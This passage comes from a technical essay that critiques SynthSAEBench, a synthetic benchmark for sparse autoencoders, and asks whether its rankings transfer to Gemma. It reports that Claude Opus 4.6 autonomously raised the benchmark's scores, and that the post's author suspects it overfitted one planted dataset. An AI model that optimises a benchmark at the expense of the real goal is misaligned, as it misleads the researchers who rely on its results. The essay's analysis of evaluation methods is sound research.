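Sparse probing tracks MCC reasonably well, but it saturates. With 16 latents, almost every SAE classifies single features with over 99 percent accuracy, although their MCCs range from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its standard setting is unrelated to MCC and falls as F1 rises. SCR at its standard setting ranks the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though it looks acceptable when the oracle is left out.

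Tests on Gemma-2-2B add evidence that doesn't depend on planted data. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. At the standard setting, SCR also fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs in a group of four. This last drop may reflect a real change in the SAEs, since a score that is sensitive to absorption should fall if flat SAEs absorb more as training goes on. Tracking the absorption rate over the same training runs would test this, but the audit leaves out the absorption rate because it measures one fault, not overall quality.

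Small differences between SAEs are hard to detect with any of these scores. The audit compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different version scored best in each round of training.

### What agreement between rankings is worth

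Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models because the benchmark reproduces five patterns already seen in those models. Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct activations poorly, while MP-SAEs do the reverse. SAEs perform worse than supervised probes, and their latents trade precision against recall. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

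The audit weakens the first parallel. Some of the Matryoshka SAE's clearest leads on Gemma were on TPP and SCR, and those leads are now weak evidence that it learned the right features. Its much lower absorption still supports the parallel, as does its smaller lead over BatchTopK in probing. The audit affects the parallel for MP-SAEs less, because Chanin found TPP and SCR too slow to run on them and instead used absorption and a large probing suite of the kind the audit found most reliable.

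Relying on probing is somewhat circular, however. Probing is trusted partly because it tracks MCC on SynthSAEBench, so using it to show that SynthSAEBench gives the right ranking for language models assumes that it also tracks recovery in language models. The audit's tests on Gemma help a little, since probing gave repeatable scores and separated very different SAEs, but repeatable scores could still measure something other than recovery.

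There are also only five designs, so a random ordering would get both the first and last places right one time in 20. The synthetic ranking is unsettled too, because the Matryoshka SAE came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark.

Researchers also knew all five patterns before the benchmark appeared. Reproducing known results counts in the benchmark's favor, but a stricter test is whether an improvement found on planted data later works on a language model. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a post by one of the benchmark's creators, describes the closest attempt so far. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to improve scores on SynthSAEBench and let it propose, run and write up experiments, occasionally making suggestions. In about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

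One change, taken from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, refines the latents' activations over a few rounds, each using the error left by the previous round. On language models, this change seemed to break the SAE at the setting that had worked on planted data, and at milder settings its effect was indistinguishable from noise. Another change limited how far the larger prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE could influence the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues had already tried a stricter version on Gemma, where it reduced absorption at low L0 values but made probing worse.

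The post describes the only direct attempt to carry gains from SynthSAEBench over to a language model, and its results don't settle whether the gains transfer. Testing one change properly on language models can cost over $1,000. The post's author does suspect that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to one planted dataset.

### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the benchmark serves as a lower bound. Their argument assumes only that a design that fails on the benchmark has "little hope on real LLMs", so it doesn't require the rankings to match.

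When an SAE does badly on a language model, a common defense is that the model's features may not be linear directions. This can't explain poor results on planted data, where the features are linear by construction. Supervised probes succeed on that data, which suggests that the problem is how the SAE learns. Screening a new design on planted data also takes little compute.

But the conclusion follows only if the planted data are at least as easy as real activations in every way that matters to the method. Their linearity makes them easier, but the other settings are guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how hierarchical they are. The firing rates and tree shapes are just as uncertain.

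Some of those guesses may make the benchmark harder than a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would have a typical nearest-neighbour cosine below 0.1, compared with 0.15 on the benchmark. MP-SAEs exploit overlap on the benchmark, so their failure there is weaker evidence about large models than about small ones. The benchmark's parent features also seldom fire without a child.

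The narrow dictionary is another handicap. In a comment on the Claude experiment, its author reports training only a decoder with 4,096 atoms, given the true activations, and getting an MCC of about 0.87. Even an SAE with a perfect encoder would therefore score well below 1 under the ordinary reconstruction loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the narrow width deliberately and think a good method should cope with it. That goal is fair, but the ratio of four features per latent is another guess.

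Linear data can also be hard for some methods. *From Flat to Hierarchical* was motivated partly by signs that networks also contain nonlinear and multi-dimensional features. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A method built for such features could do poorly on isolated directions and still be useful on a real model.

A dataset from Korznikov and colleagues appears to be a counterexample. They planted independent, equally frequent features, 32 per dimension. Although every feature was a linear direction, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them. Using that dataset as a minimum requirement would have ruled out the design with the lowest absorption on Gemma.

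A defender of the argument could reply that 32 features per dimension is unrealistically crowded. That may be right, but it means the verdict depends on the generator's settings. A defender could also reply that doing better than other SAEs on Gemma is not the same as recovering Gemma's features, and that perhaps every current design fails to recover them. This second reply is harder to answer, but it makes the argument untestable for now, because no score on a language model can show that a method has recovered the model's features.

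A failure on planted data is more convincing when we know its cause and can check that the same cause is present in the language model. The cause of absorption is present, because the word "short" never occurs without its first letter. The cause of the overlap that MP-SAEs exploit is harder to check, because it depends on the model's size and its number of features, and we know only the size.

### What a stronger transfer test would need

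The best test would fix its predictions, including effect sizes as well as rankings, before anyone trains an SAE on a language model. The calculations for nested training could supply such predictions. They imply that a Matryoshka SAE's parent latent fires more strongly when a child is present, and that the parent's atom leans further towards its more frequent children. Researchers could check this with first-letter latents, because they can count how often each word occurs among the words with its first letter. A match across many words would be stronger evidence than agreement about which of five designs ranks first.

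The toy and language-model settings also need to be scored with the same metric. The variant of the absorption metric that uses each latent's share of the probe's direction needs no text or prompts, so one could run it on a planted tree and compare its result with the true absorption. This would show how many cases the metric misses, especially where the parent latent fires weakly. The central comparison between 0.49 and 0.05 rests on a metric that nobody has yet checked against known features.

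The generator's settings should be based on measurements where possible. One such measurement is the eight-to-one ratio of strengths for "short", and repeating it for many words would give a realistic range. Settings that nobody can measure, such as the number of features, should be varied widely, and only rankings that hold across those variations are worth testing on a language model. The audit shows how much the settings can matter, since the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across plausible variants of SynthSAEBench. In the language-model tests, each design needs several training runs, and the SAEs need the same L0 and a similar amount of tuning.

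An experimenter could also add a small tree of features, a known parent and its children, to Gemma's real activations at chosen rates and strengths. The SAE would then have to find the planted features among everything else the model represents. The planted directions would still be artificial, and the model would not have learned to use them. Networks trained on board games do learn and use their features, but researchers have only an incomplete list of those features. Success on both tests would be stronger evidence that a method works on language models than success on either alone.
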